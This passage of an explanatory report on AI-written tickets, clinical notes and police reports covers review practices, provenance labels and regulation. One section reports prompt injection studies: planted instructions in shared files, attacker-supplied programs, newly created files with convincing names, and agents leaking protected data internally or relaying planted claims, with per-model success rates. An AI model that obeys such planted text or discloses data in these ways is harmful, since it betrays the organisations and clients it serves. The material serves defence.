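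AppOmni recommends these settings:

- **Supervised mode** for any tool that can change records or send email, so that a person approves each action.
- **The override setting left off**, as it is by default. Turning it on lets every tool of an agent act without approval if any one of them can.
- **Separate teams for separate tasks**, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one that changes records.
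- **Monitoring** for actions that don't fit the original request. AppOmni sells a product for this, so it has an interest in recommending it.

Putting agents in separate teams limits the harm even if nobody notices the attack. Costello's first agent could not have copied the restricted ticket alone, so the planted text would have done much less if there had been no other agent to call on. Supervised mode helps only if the administrator reads the request before approving it.

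### Attack rates in shared workspaces

More recently, *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents on banking, consulting and law tasks in simulated workplaces, each with email, chat, a calendar and 115 to 328 files. The attacker was usually a coworker who could add files to shared folders but could not see the protected information the agent was using. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an unauthorised action, such as disclosing that information.

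The table shows seven of the 12 models. The first two columns of results cover instructions planted in files or messages. The third covers a program that an attacker supplied and an unsuspecting user asked the agent to run.

| Model | Read the planted text | Followed it | Attack through a program succeeded | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
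| GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 0% | 80% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 43% | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 17% | 100% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Average of all 12 | 89% | 23% | 73% | 41% |

Most of the models read the planted text, so the differences in the second column mainly reflect how they responded to it. Several of the newest models almost always ignored its instructions. They were much less careful with programs, especially ones they could not easily inspect. A support agent should therefore be cautious about asking an assistant to run a script attached to a ticket.

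Each figure in the first three columns comes from 30 runs. A rate of 0% in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so it does not show that a model is immune. The overall rates also depend on the mix of attacks, and the second column is more relevant to an organisation whose agents cannot run programs.

*APEX-Harm* measures actions and disclosures, so a low rate does not mean a model will keep false claims out of an entry. GPT-6 Astra followed none of the instructions planted in files and messages, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, relayed planted claims in ten of Brooker's 80 attacked outputs. The two studies used different tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable, but together with the results for falsified documents, they suggest that a buyer should test separately whether a model obeys planted instructions and whether it repeats planted claims.

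Agents were also more willing to disclose information inside the organisation than outside it. They often refused to send it to an external address, but treated putting a passphrase in a shared folder, or details of a confidential task in a calendar event, as a normal part of the job. A control that only inspects outgoing email would miss these internal disclosures. An agent that writes to shared records also needs limits on which internal readers can see what it writes.

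The quality of an agent's finished work is a poor guide to whether it followed planted instructions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average task score, 0.877 out of 1, although a third of the attacks on it succeeded. A manager who checked only the agent's report could approve it without knowing that the agent had also copied client information into a shared folder, which the log of its actions would show.

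Attackers did better by creating a new file with a relevant name than by adding text to an existing one. In tests on two models, attacks using new files succeeded in 50% and 75% of runs, while those that changed existing files succeeded in at most 10%. The attacker needed only a few words about the task, such as the company's name and the type of analysis, to choose a convincing file name. Restricting who can add files to the folders an agent searches is a simple way to reduce this risk.

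No model in these studies resisted every attack, so the system around the model has to limit what a successful attack can do. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson, the list's founder, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and enforcing limits on what it can access and do. Requiring approval before posting can help, as can labelling outside text so that a later model can identify it. But an agent that only summarises tickets does not need to open other customers' records, run programs or send email. If it lacks those permissions, an attacker can still corrupt its summary with planted text but cannot use it to steal a restricted file.

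## Review before an entry is filed

Taking permissions away from an agent limits what an attacker can do with it, but the agent can still put a false sentence in a summary. A review before filing is the last chance to remove that sentence before colleagues rely on it. An organisation has to decide which entries to review and should measure how many errors its reviewers catch, because they may catch far fewer than they think.

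### Four approval arrangements

The strictest arrangement is draft only. The model shows its text to the user but cannot write to the record, and the user writes the entry, taking whatever they want from the draft. If each entry needs approval, the model's text goes into the record system but stays provisional until a named person accepts it. A looser arrangement lets the model file automatically in fields that accept only values from a fixed list. The loosest lets the model file whole entries, and staff audit a random sample afterwards.

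| Arrangement | Suitable when | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | An error could do serious harm and the text depends on judgement | The risk assessment in a child's social care file | Users can paste in the whole draft unread |
| Approval of each entry | Later readers will act on the text and the approver knows what happened | A clinical note or a ticket's resolution notes | Approval can become a reflex |
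| Automatic filing in restricted fields | A wrong value is easy to reverse and triggers nothing important | The language of a support ticket | Someone may later connect the field to an automatic process |
| Automatic filing with sampled audit | There are many entries, with few readers and little potential for harm | Summaries of routine calls, kept out of the knowledge base | Most errors stay in the record |

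Whether an entry needs review should depend more on the harm it could do than on its length. Even a clinical code, which seems ideal for automatic filing because it is a single value from a fixed list, can cause harm. The London man who was invited to a diabetic eye screening did not have diabetes, only a false diagnosis in his record. A person should approve any field that triggers an action, and the organisation should check again whenever someone connects new software to a field a model fills in.

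A sampled audit can estimate the error rate, but it leaves most errors where they are. If staff audit 5% of entries, each faulty entry has a 95% chance of escaping. A recurring error has to appear in 59 entries before there is a 95% chance that the sample includes even one of them:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

That may be acceptable for a clumsy call summary, but not for a wrong dose. It is also a poor defence wherever outsiders can write to the material a model reads, because an attacker may need only one entry.

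Having someone approve each entry helps most with false and missing statements. An approver who knows only one case can't tell whether its fix is safe elsewhere, a planted phone number may look normal, and code in an entry could run in the approver's own browser. Those risks need the scope fields, approved values and safe display described earlier, whoever approves the text. Approval would have suited the answer that Meta's agent posted without it, because the engineer who asked the question could have judged the reply.

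### What official guidance expects of reviewers

Official guidance on AI scribes has largely settled on approval of each entry. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health services. Only 13 dealt directly with AI scribes, and the rest covered related subjects such as medical devices. The strongest agreement among the 13 was that AI-written text remains provisional until a clinician has checked it.

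Atiku calls this convention the "drafting fiction". As with a legal fiction, everyone treats the text as a draft until a recognised act, the clinician's approval, makes it a record. The term doesn't imply bad faith. The convention is useful because it lets a hospital adopt the software while promising patients that a professional controls their notes.

Review before filing works only if the clinician actually checks the note, and the documents do little to ensure this. Few of them specify how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. They also leave open whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript or the recording. The issuing bodies warn about invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and "does" in place of "does not", but give clinicians no method for finding these errors. An English testing report in the collection found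 that products' accuracy changed as suppliers updated them, so a reviewer who has learned one version's typical mistakes may look for the wrong ones in the next.

Atiku argues that when clinicians lack time and support, their approval mainly makes them answerable for errors that the software helped create. This is one researcher's reading of a purposive selection of documents, and it cannot show what hospitals do in practice. Some hospitals may give clinicians more time than the guidance requires.

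The one concrete technical rule in the collection comes from Ontario's privacy commissioner, who expects scribe software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and to prevent its disclosure until someone has. This ensures that someone reviews the text before others read it, but it doesn't improve the review itself.

### How many errors doctors catch

Biro and colleagues tested review in a 2025 simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care physicians each handled 18 messages from fictional patients, with AI-written replies to edit and send. Four of the replies had serious errors. One had a mistake in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach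 bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* found that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty AI-written replies on average. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty reply without any edits, and all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Afterwards, 75% considered the drafts safe to use and 90% trusted them.

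At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the reply unedited. So for every faulty reply, at least one physician in five edited it but left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as proof of careful review would count these reviews as successes.

The simulation included only 20 physicians and four errors, so its figure is rough at best. The physicians also had no real patient to worry about, and clinicians may be warier in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers live pilots in which clinicians made little use of AI-drafted replies and nearly all the drafts needed editing. But the simulation showed that someone can edit a reply without noticing its errors.

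Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. A survey at a Romanian hospital fits this explanation. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked 56 staff who regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents how they checked the results. The staff reported checking an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Nearly two-thirds had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient. People tend to overstate how carefully they work, so the true share is probably below 70%.

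Training reviewers may not be enough. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviews research on diagnosis with AI, including a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats this result as preliminary because it comes from a single trial, but it is still a reason to measure what trained reviewers catch before counting training as a safeguard.

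### Why dictated notes improved more

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), credits human review with reducing clinically significant errors in notes dictated through speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If reviewers can remove nearly nine-tenths of these errors, approval looks like a strong control.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that physicians at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly. Each percentage is the share of notes with at least one such error.

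| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came before the physician saw the note. Professional transcriptionists, who edited each text against the recording, reduced significant errors by 91%. The physicians then reduced the remaining errors by 49%. An AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the 49% is more relevant to a clinician who signs its notes. It is better than the one-third that the physicians in the simulation caught, but the gap is far smaller than in the headline figures.

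Several differences could explain the rest. The physicians who signed dictated notes were checking their own words about their own patients, while those in the simulation were checking a model's advice to strangers. Speech-recognition errors also tend to be easier to spot than a language model's mistakes, which usually fit the sentences around them. In one dictated note, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated", which makes no sense in context. But the oxycodone instruction in another dictated note lost the abbreviation for "as needed" and still read like a normal order to take the drug every four hours. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician caught the error.

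Even obvious problems remained in signed notes. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that some physicians barely review their notes, if at all.

Error rates probably don't explain the difference. About 22% of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, compared with 15% of the notes that reached the physicians for signing. If rare errors make people less vigilant, reviewers might do even worse with a scribe that makes serious mistakes in only one note in 20.

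An organisation without its own data could assume, for planning, that a busy professional catches between a third and a half of serious errors (the share c in the exposure formula). Review would still be worth having at that rate, but it would miss at least half of these errors.

### Why omissions are hard to see

A reviewer can find an omission only by remembering or looking up what should be there, whereas a false statement is on the page to be questioned. O'Kane and colleagues consider omissions particularly hard to spot for this reason. Full headings and complete sentences add to the difficulty because they make a note look complete. Reviewers also expect gaps, since a good note leaves out most of what people said.

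However, the evidence that people miss omissions more often than other errors is weak. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the false statements. The omissions may have been no harder to catch because the physicians had the patient's message, with its warning signs, in front of them.

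As noted in the discussion of audits, omissions are much harder for models to detect than false statements. In this companion to their census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues tested models on notes in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. Omissions are probably harder because language models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a missing fact leaves no text to relate.

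The hardest omissions to detect are those where the fact still appears elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy that is in the history but not in the allergy field. Fox and colleagues made 57 such omissions for their main test. One of their two best methods flagged none of these notes, and the other flagged four.

### What automated checkers can do

Automated tools are best at checking statements that are present in a text. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a checker that breaks a model-written summary into separate claims and uses another model to look for support for each in the patient's record. Its verdicts matched the agreed judgement of clinicians up to 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the checker, because an agreed verdict varies less than one person's opinion. The medical journal NEJM AI has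 since published the Stanford work, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

High overall agreement can hide poor performance on the statements that matter most. If 95% of the claims in a summary are true, a checker that approved everything would be right 95% of the time. The clinicians themselves agreed much less often, 31% to 51% of the time, when a claim lacked support or the record did not address it. A buyer should therefore ask how many unsupported claims a checker catches. A checker of this kind also accepts whatever is already in the record, so it would treat a false diabetes diagnosis from last year as support for repeating it.

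Models can also check for omissions once someone tells them what to look for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts that a hospital summary should contain, and several models voted on whether each was there. The models' verdicts agreed with a seven-physician panel more closely than a single expert's did (81% versus 67%, where 0 means chance agreement). But the clinicians had already done the difficult part by deciding which facts mattered.

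Fox and colleagues had models do both parts. Their more elaborate method uses one model to list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removes weak items and grades the rest by severity. A third checks the note for each remaining fact, and the system flags the note if a critical one is missing. The simpler method asks a single model to list the facts and then check the note for them, and lets it reason before answering.

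| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design without a fact list | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.04 | A score |
| One model lists facts, then checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 | A score |
| Separate models list, grade and check | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |

The design without a fact list is useless for this purpose because it flagged complete notes almost as often as incomplete ones. The more expensive of the other two designs catches fewer omissions, but its flags are more useful. A reviewer can act on "the clindamycin allergy is missing from the note" in seconds, but has to reread everything after a low score.

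Most of these tests used GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's latest model. A Google model did better with a similar prompt and no fact list, flagging about 20% of incomplete notes and 2% of complete ones, but it still found omissions much harder to detect than false statements. Newer models may well improve on all these figures.

The settings also failed on real scribe notes from the census. The single-model method flagged 85% of notes with a verified omission, but also 44% of notes with no problem found in the census, though some of these probably did have gaps. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold, the rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 notes lacked something important, the checker would correctly flag about 64 of them, miss the other 136, and raise about 42 false alarms.

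The method that uses separate models is weak at finding invented facts, because a fabricated sentence doesn't make a note less complete. An organisation that uses it also needs a check for false statements. The single-model method did not have this weakness, and almost always scored a note with added or altered content lower than the same note without the error. Automated review is also fast enough to be practical. A model described in the review *Artificial Authority* took 22 seconds to assess a summary, a task that took physicians about ten minutes.

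A checker should run before the human review and show the reviewer specific points to look at, never a message such as "no problems found". Sánchez reports that when an AI system missed a cancer, the accuracy of the people reading the same images fell sharply. Reviewers of notes could easily become less accurate in the same way if they see an all-clear from a tool that misses two-thirds of omissions.

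### Designing the review

A reviewer needs the source beside the draft. Selecting a sentence should bring up the part of the transcript or play the part of the recording that supports it or, for a ticket, bring up the supporting message or log entry. Fox and colleagues found published catch rates for human reviewers from about 25% to 92%, and they name access to the source as one reason for the range. The higher rates also came from easier tasks, so these figures don't show how much access to the source helps on its own.

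Links from the draft to the source don't help the reviewer find omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to select. Before opening the draft, the reviewer should, as in an audit, list the few points the next reader must know, then look for each one. A checker could add to the list but should not replace it. The evidence for starting with a list comes from models, so an organisation should test whether it helps its own staff.

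Reviewers should confirm some fields separately. In a clinical note, these include allergies, medicines and doses, new diagnoses and any codes attached to them. In a support ticket, they might include payment details and changes to security settings. The screen should show each value with its source and require the reviewer to confirm it, correct it or mark it as not discussed. The last option would have given the clinician an easy way to reject the aspirin allergy that a scribe invented from an inaudible answer. For the few values that could kill someone if wrong, the reviewer can enter the value without seeing the model's version, and the software can compare the two. If reviewers had to confirm every field, they would soon click through them all without checking.

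O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 appointments a day would spend 90 minutes on review. If the clinic has already filled that time with extra appointments, the reviews will be too short.

Proper review may even take more time than the tool saves. Tim Burdick, a family physician quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, guesses that AI-drafted messages substantially help only when doctors edit less than 30% of the text. An organisation should measure how much time the tool saves once entries are reviewed to the standard it wants. If the tool saves little time, the organisation has no good reason to accept the extra risk.

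Review can also come late. Half of the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues studied went unsigned for more than 23 hours, and one for 146 days, while other staff could read them. Ontario's rule would prevent this, but it could also leave a doctor who sees the patient that evening without a note. A sensible compromise is to block routine access and automatic reuse until review, let treating staff open the draft after a clear warning, and alert a manager when a draft has been unsigned for more than a day.

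### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by putting deliberate mistakes into a few drafts, recording where they are, and counting how many the reviewers correct. This is called seeded-error testing. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, with software that shows them images of weapons that aren't in the bag.

For support tickets, the test can use copies of closed cases, because the reviewer can read the full source. A realistic test of a scribe has to plant an error in drafts of the clinician's own recent notes, because clinicians can't remember an appointment they didn't attend. The software must then remove the error before the note reaches the record, even if the reviewer approves the note, and show the reviewer what they missed. It should not file any note until it has confirmed the removal. An organisation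 that can't guarantee this should use simulated consultations instead.

The seeded errors should resemble those found in the organisation's audits, including omissions and facts under the wrong heading. They should also be rare. If every fifth draft contains one, reviewers will be more alert than usual and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. If one draft in 50 contains one, a test with 50 seeded errors needs 2,500 drafts. Staff should know that the tests take place, but not when, and managers should not use the results to discipline anyone. Recording how often reviewers change something that was correct also helps, because a reviewer who rewrites everything will catch many errors and introduce others.

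Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the limits of a 95% interval as:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.6, n is the number of seeded errors, 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is roughly 46% to 72%. In the earlier exposure example, a catch rate of 60% left 100 of 250 faulty entries in the record. With this interval, the number left could be from about 70 to 135. Testing with 200 seeded errors would narrow the interval to between 53% and 67%.

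The true uncertainty is larger if a few people review most of the drafts, since one careless reviewer can account for many of the misses. Fifty errors spread across ten reviewers are also far too few to compare individuals.

An average can hide the most important result. In this example, half of the seeded errors might have been false statements and half omissions:

| Seeded error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
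|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 22 of 25 | 88% | 70% to 96% |
| Omission | 8 of 25 | 32% | 17% to 52% |
| All | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

These reviewers are good at finding false statements but need help, such as a list of facts to check for, to find omissions. Telling them to be more careful in general would probably achieve little.

If reviewers catch too few errors for the harm at stake, the organisation can move to draft only or add a second reviewer. Two people who each catch 60% of errors independently would together catch 84%. In practice they would catch fewer, because the errors the first person misses tend to be the difficult ones. The dictated notes show the same pattern: transcriptionists cut errors by 91%, and the physicians who reviewed the notes after them cut the remaining errors by 49%. A second reviewer therefore adds most when they have something the first did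 not, such as the recording.

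## Marking where an entry came from

After a reviewer approves an entry, readers see the finished text but usually not the recording, the first draft or the corrections. Provenance is a record of what produced an entry, from which sources, and who checked or changed it. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can use it to trace the diagnosis to its source, although having this record doesn't make a false entry true.

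People use "provenance" to mean several different things. A visible label, such as "Drafted with AI", shows readers that a model was involved. A source link connects a statement to the message or the moment in a recording that supports it. An edit log keeps the drafts and records who changed them. A machine-readable tag is a code that software can act on without interpreting the text. A product that advertises provenance may offer only one of these, so a buyer should ask which.

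| | Question it answers | If someone copies the text | If someone rewrites part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Was AI involved? | Stays behind unless it is part of the copied words | Still applies, but gives no idea how much AI text is left |
| Source link | What supports this statement? | Usually disappears in a plain-text paste | May lead to a passage that no longer supports the sentence |
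| Edit log | Who wrote and changed this, and when? | Stays with the original entry | Shows the change, if the system keeps old versions |
| Machine-readable tag | How should software treat this? | Disappears unless the software carries it over | Stays until a rule or a person changes it |

Copying is the bigger problem because it is so common. About half the text in the hospital records that Steinkamp and colleagues searched was duplicated. An organisation could carefully record where its original entries came from and still have no such record for the copies people read.

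Rewriting an entry mostly makes its label less informative. If a model wrote ten sentences and a clinician replaced nine, "Drafted with AI" is still accurate but nearly useless. A source link can mislead even if nobody rewrites the entry. In the earlier thumb-splint example, a link would lead to the clinician's proposal, so the reader would have to keep listening to hear the change to a wrist brace.

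### HL7's label for health records

The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a test result, a care plan or a document. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out how to mark resources that AI has produced or changed.

The guide requires a label on every resource in which AI supplied even one value. The label is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", and it goes in the meta.security field. Every resource has this field, so software can find the label without a second search and without knowing the resource's type. Developers can also mark the individual value, such as the diagnosis code in a laboratory report.

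AIAST does not show how much of the resource came from AI or whether a clinician reviewed it. An earlier HL7 draft included extra codes for this kind of context, but HL7 has since removed its experimental codes. Those details now belong in a separate, optional Provenance resource. Software must not take a missing Provenance resource as a sign that AI wasn't involved.

The label became compulsory only recently. The earlier draft strongly recommended it but didn't require it, on the grounds that labels might have adverse effects in some uses. John Moehrke, who works on the guide, argued for the change at a meeting in August 2026, pointing out that without a label, software has to keep searching for Provenance resources that may not exist. According to the notes of that meeting, Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), nearly everyone who had responded online wanted the label to be required.

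The guide is still in development. HL7 describes the current text as a continuous build for trial use that changes regularly and is not an authorised publication. A hospital can ask suppliers to follow the guide, but the contract should name a version.

A missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Each label is a declaration by the system that produced the data, and the guide does not cover detecting undeclared AI text. If a clinician pastes a paragraph from a chatbot, the record software probably won't detect it or add a label.

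The guide also defines an AI algorithm very broadly, as any computer logic that might later affect confidence in the data. Read literally, that definition could cover much of a modern health record. A doctor who sees the label on nearly every entry can't use it to decide which ones to check.

### One note through a provenance record

Suppose a trainee doctor sees a patient with chest pain. The AI scribe's draft leaves out the patient's breathlessness and includes an aspirin allergy that nobody mentioned. The trainee corrects both mistakes, and a supervising doctor approves the note.

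Each FHIR Provenance resource describes one activity, according to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, so a full history of this note needs three resources. The table gives the FHIR field names in brackets.

| | Drafting | Editing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result (target) | Note, version 1 | Note, version 2 | Note, version 2, signed |
| Time (occurred) | 10:41 | 10:46 | 10:52 |
| Who or what did it (agent) | The scribe, recorded as a device with its maker and version | The trainee, as author | The supervising doctor, as verifier |
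| What they used (entity) | Transcript, medication list, prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 |

A scribe and the language model inside it can come from different companies and have separate version numbers. Either one can affect the notes, so the device entry should identify both. HL7's guide also has a place for the model card, the developer's description of the model and its training.

HL7's worked example puts the AI author and the human verifier in a single Provenance resource. This is shorter, but it gives one time for both and leaves out the editing. Separate times show how long the reviewer had to read the entry. If someone approved a two-page note four seconds after it appeared, they didn't read it. A ten-minute gap is much weaker evidence that they did, since they may have been doing something else.

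None of these fields lists the corrections. To learn that the trainee removed an aspirin allergy, a reader has to compare version 1 with version 2, which works only if the system kept both. FHIR does not require every system to keep versions. It also allows a Provenance resource to refer to things that nobody can open, so a record can correctly name a recording that the hospital deleted after the doctor signed. NHS England's guidance permits that deletion.

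That leaves a choice between protecting privacy and being able to check entries. One compromise is to delete the audio but keep the short transcript passages that support entries about allergies, doses and new diagnoses. A transcript can contain misheard words, so the reviewer should check those passages against the audio before it is deleted. The prompt needs protection too, because it may contain patient data.

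The application that makes a change also writes the Provenance resource, so a scribe's provenance is partly self-reported. The system that receives a request often creates another FHIR resource, AuditEvent, which can record who read an entry as well as who changed it. If the two records conflict, someone should find out why.

Many tools use several models in a row. At the August meeting, participants discussed software that turns a phone call into a completed questionnaire. Gino Canessa of Microsoft said this would need separate Provenance resources for transcribing the call, extracting the facts and filling in the form. HL7's guide does not explain how to describe such a chain. Malte Sussdorff, who has implemented the guide at two German practices with about ten doctors, saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own provenance. If a note contains the wrong drug, staff can then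 see whether the error came from the transcription or from a later model.

Sussdorff said connecting the guide to the product took about an hour with an AI agent, followed by a day of implementation. Other developers may need longer, particularly if their systems don't already keep each intermediate result. Sussdorff is also building a screen that shows "AI assisted" beside a field and opens the full provenance when the reader clicks. Health Samurai describes another team that stores source links on each resource. Sam Schifman of Red Hat thinks the links belong in Provenance, because otherwise every program that reads the resource has to carry them.

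Copying text into another note still loses the record of where it came from. Suppose a colleague pastes a sentence from this note into next month's. The new note is a separate resource, and its provenance will normally list the colleague as the author. FHIR has a "quotation" role for linking a resource to the one it quotes, but a plain paste doesn't create that link. Developers would have to make the record software's paste function add it.

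Upgrading to a new release of FHIR can also cause problems. HL7's guide uses release 4 and puts the AIAST code in a Provenance field called "reason". The draft of release 6 renames that field and drops a role that the guide uses for prompts and model cards. An organisation that keeps records for decades will have to convert its provenance data as carefully as it converts the notes.

### Police reports in California

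California law requires police to do some of this. *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, presents SB 524 (now *Penal Code section 13663*) as a response to AI hallucinations in documents that can lead to people losing their freedom.

Each agency must have a policy that requires AI-assisted reports to name every AI program used and to state that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio used in the report.

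Keeping the draft helps if someone later disputes a sentence. If the sentence is in the first draft, a defence lawyer knows to compare it with the footage. If it isn't, someone added it later and the officer can explain why. Under the law, a draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement, so an officer who corrects the AI's version doesn't appear to have given two conflicting accounts.

Under these requirements, an agency doesn't have to keep the drafts between the first and the last, or record the program's version, the prompt or the time of each change. It must identify the footage, but this section of the code doesn't require it to keep the footage.

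The definition of AI is also narrow. It covers systems that draft a report from camera footage, audio or an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report seems to fall outside it. An organisation that borrows these rules for its own records should apply the duty to any AI-written text that enters the record, whatever type of product wrote it.

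### A football match that never took place

A police case in England shows why readers may need more than a label. In October 2025, after receiving advice from West Midlands Police, Birmingham's safety advisory group decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. The police material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

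Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, at first denied to MPs that AI was the cause. He corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee in January 2026, two months after the match at Aston Villa. He wrote that the nonexistent match had come from Microsoft Copilot.

The advisory group also had other information, so the false claim about a match may not have changed its decision. But the group received the claim as police information, which carries authority. An AI label might have prompted someone to ask about it. A rule that every past incident needs a link to a report of it would have worked better, because nobody could have found a genuine report of this match. An edit log showing who added the sentence, and from where, could also have kept the chief constable from giving MPs the wrong explanation.

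### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets two transparency duties for written text. Companies that provide AI systems must mark generated text in a machine-readable format. Organisations that use the systems must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. The second duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

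A support ticket or clinical note is not normally published to inform the public, so an organisation is unlikely to have to label it under Article 50. Whether it must label a knowledge article on a public website is less clear and depends on the article's subject. The marking duty, as worded, doesn't depend on publication, but the Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A company that sells a scribe or a ticket summariser needs legal advice on whether that exemption covers its product.

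Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Systems on the market by then had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that this grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

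The Commission's guidelines became final later than the duties they explain. The July decision, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's website now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

Faegre Drinker reports that an accompanying code of practice generally expects providers to use several layers of marking. This makes sense because marks fail in different ways. A mark in a file's metadata disappears when someone pastes the words into a ticket. A watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, survives pasting but weakens as people edit, and a two-line resolution note may be too short to show it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject the concern that watermarks make writing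 worse, and that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text.

Even if a mark survives, it shows only that a model produced the words. It doesn't link to the customer's email or identify who approved the summary. An organisation whose supplier complies with Article 50 still has to build its own source links and edit logs.

### Whether labels change what readers do

Several experiments have found that people trust text less when they believe AI was involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same medical advice under different labels. Participants rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic when the label named AI, even alongside a doctor. This matters for AI scribes because a model and a clinician usually produce the notes together.

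Lowering readers' trust in a text helps only if the text is unreliable. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. A clinician who reacts the same way to a labelled note might ignore a real allergy.

Other readers barely react to an AI label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, with an AI label, a human label or no label. Most participants believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was. In the Meta incident, the employee also followed the agent's advice with a disclaimer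 in front of them, though this is a single case.

These results can all be true, because people may give AI text lower ratings and still go along with an argument they find convincing. None of the three experiments involved staff reading a colleague's file, or measured whether readers open the source before acting, which is the behaviour that matters most for a shared record.

A label can also make unlabelled text look safer than it is. Palm and colleagues found hallucinations in physicians' own notes too, and a reader who checked only the labelled notes would miss them.

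A label that shows who checked what would probably help more than one that only mentions AI. For example, it could read: "AI draft of a phone call. Dr Shah checked the allergies and doses against the recording. Nobody checked the family history." The reader then knows which part to doubt. The scope and expiry fields described earlier could appear in the same place.

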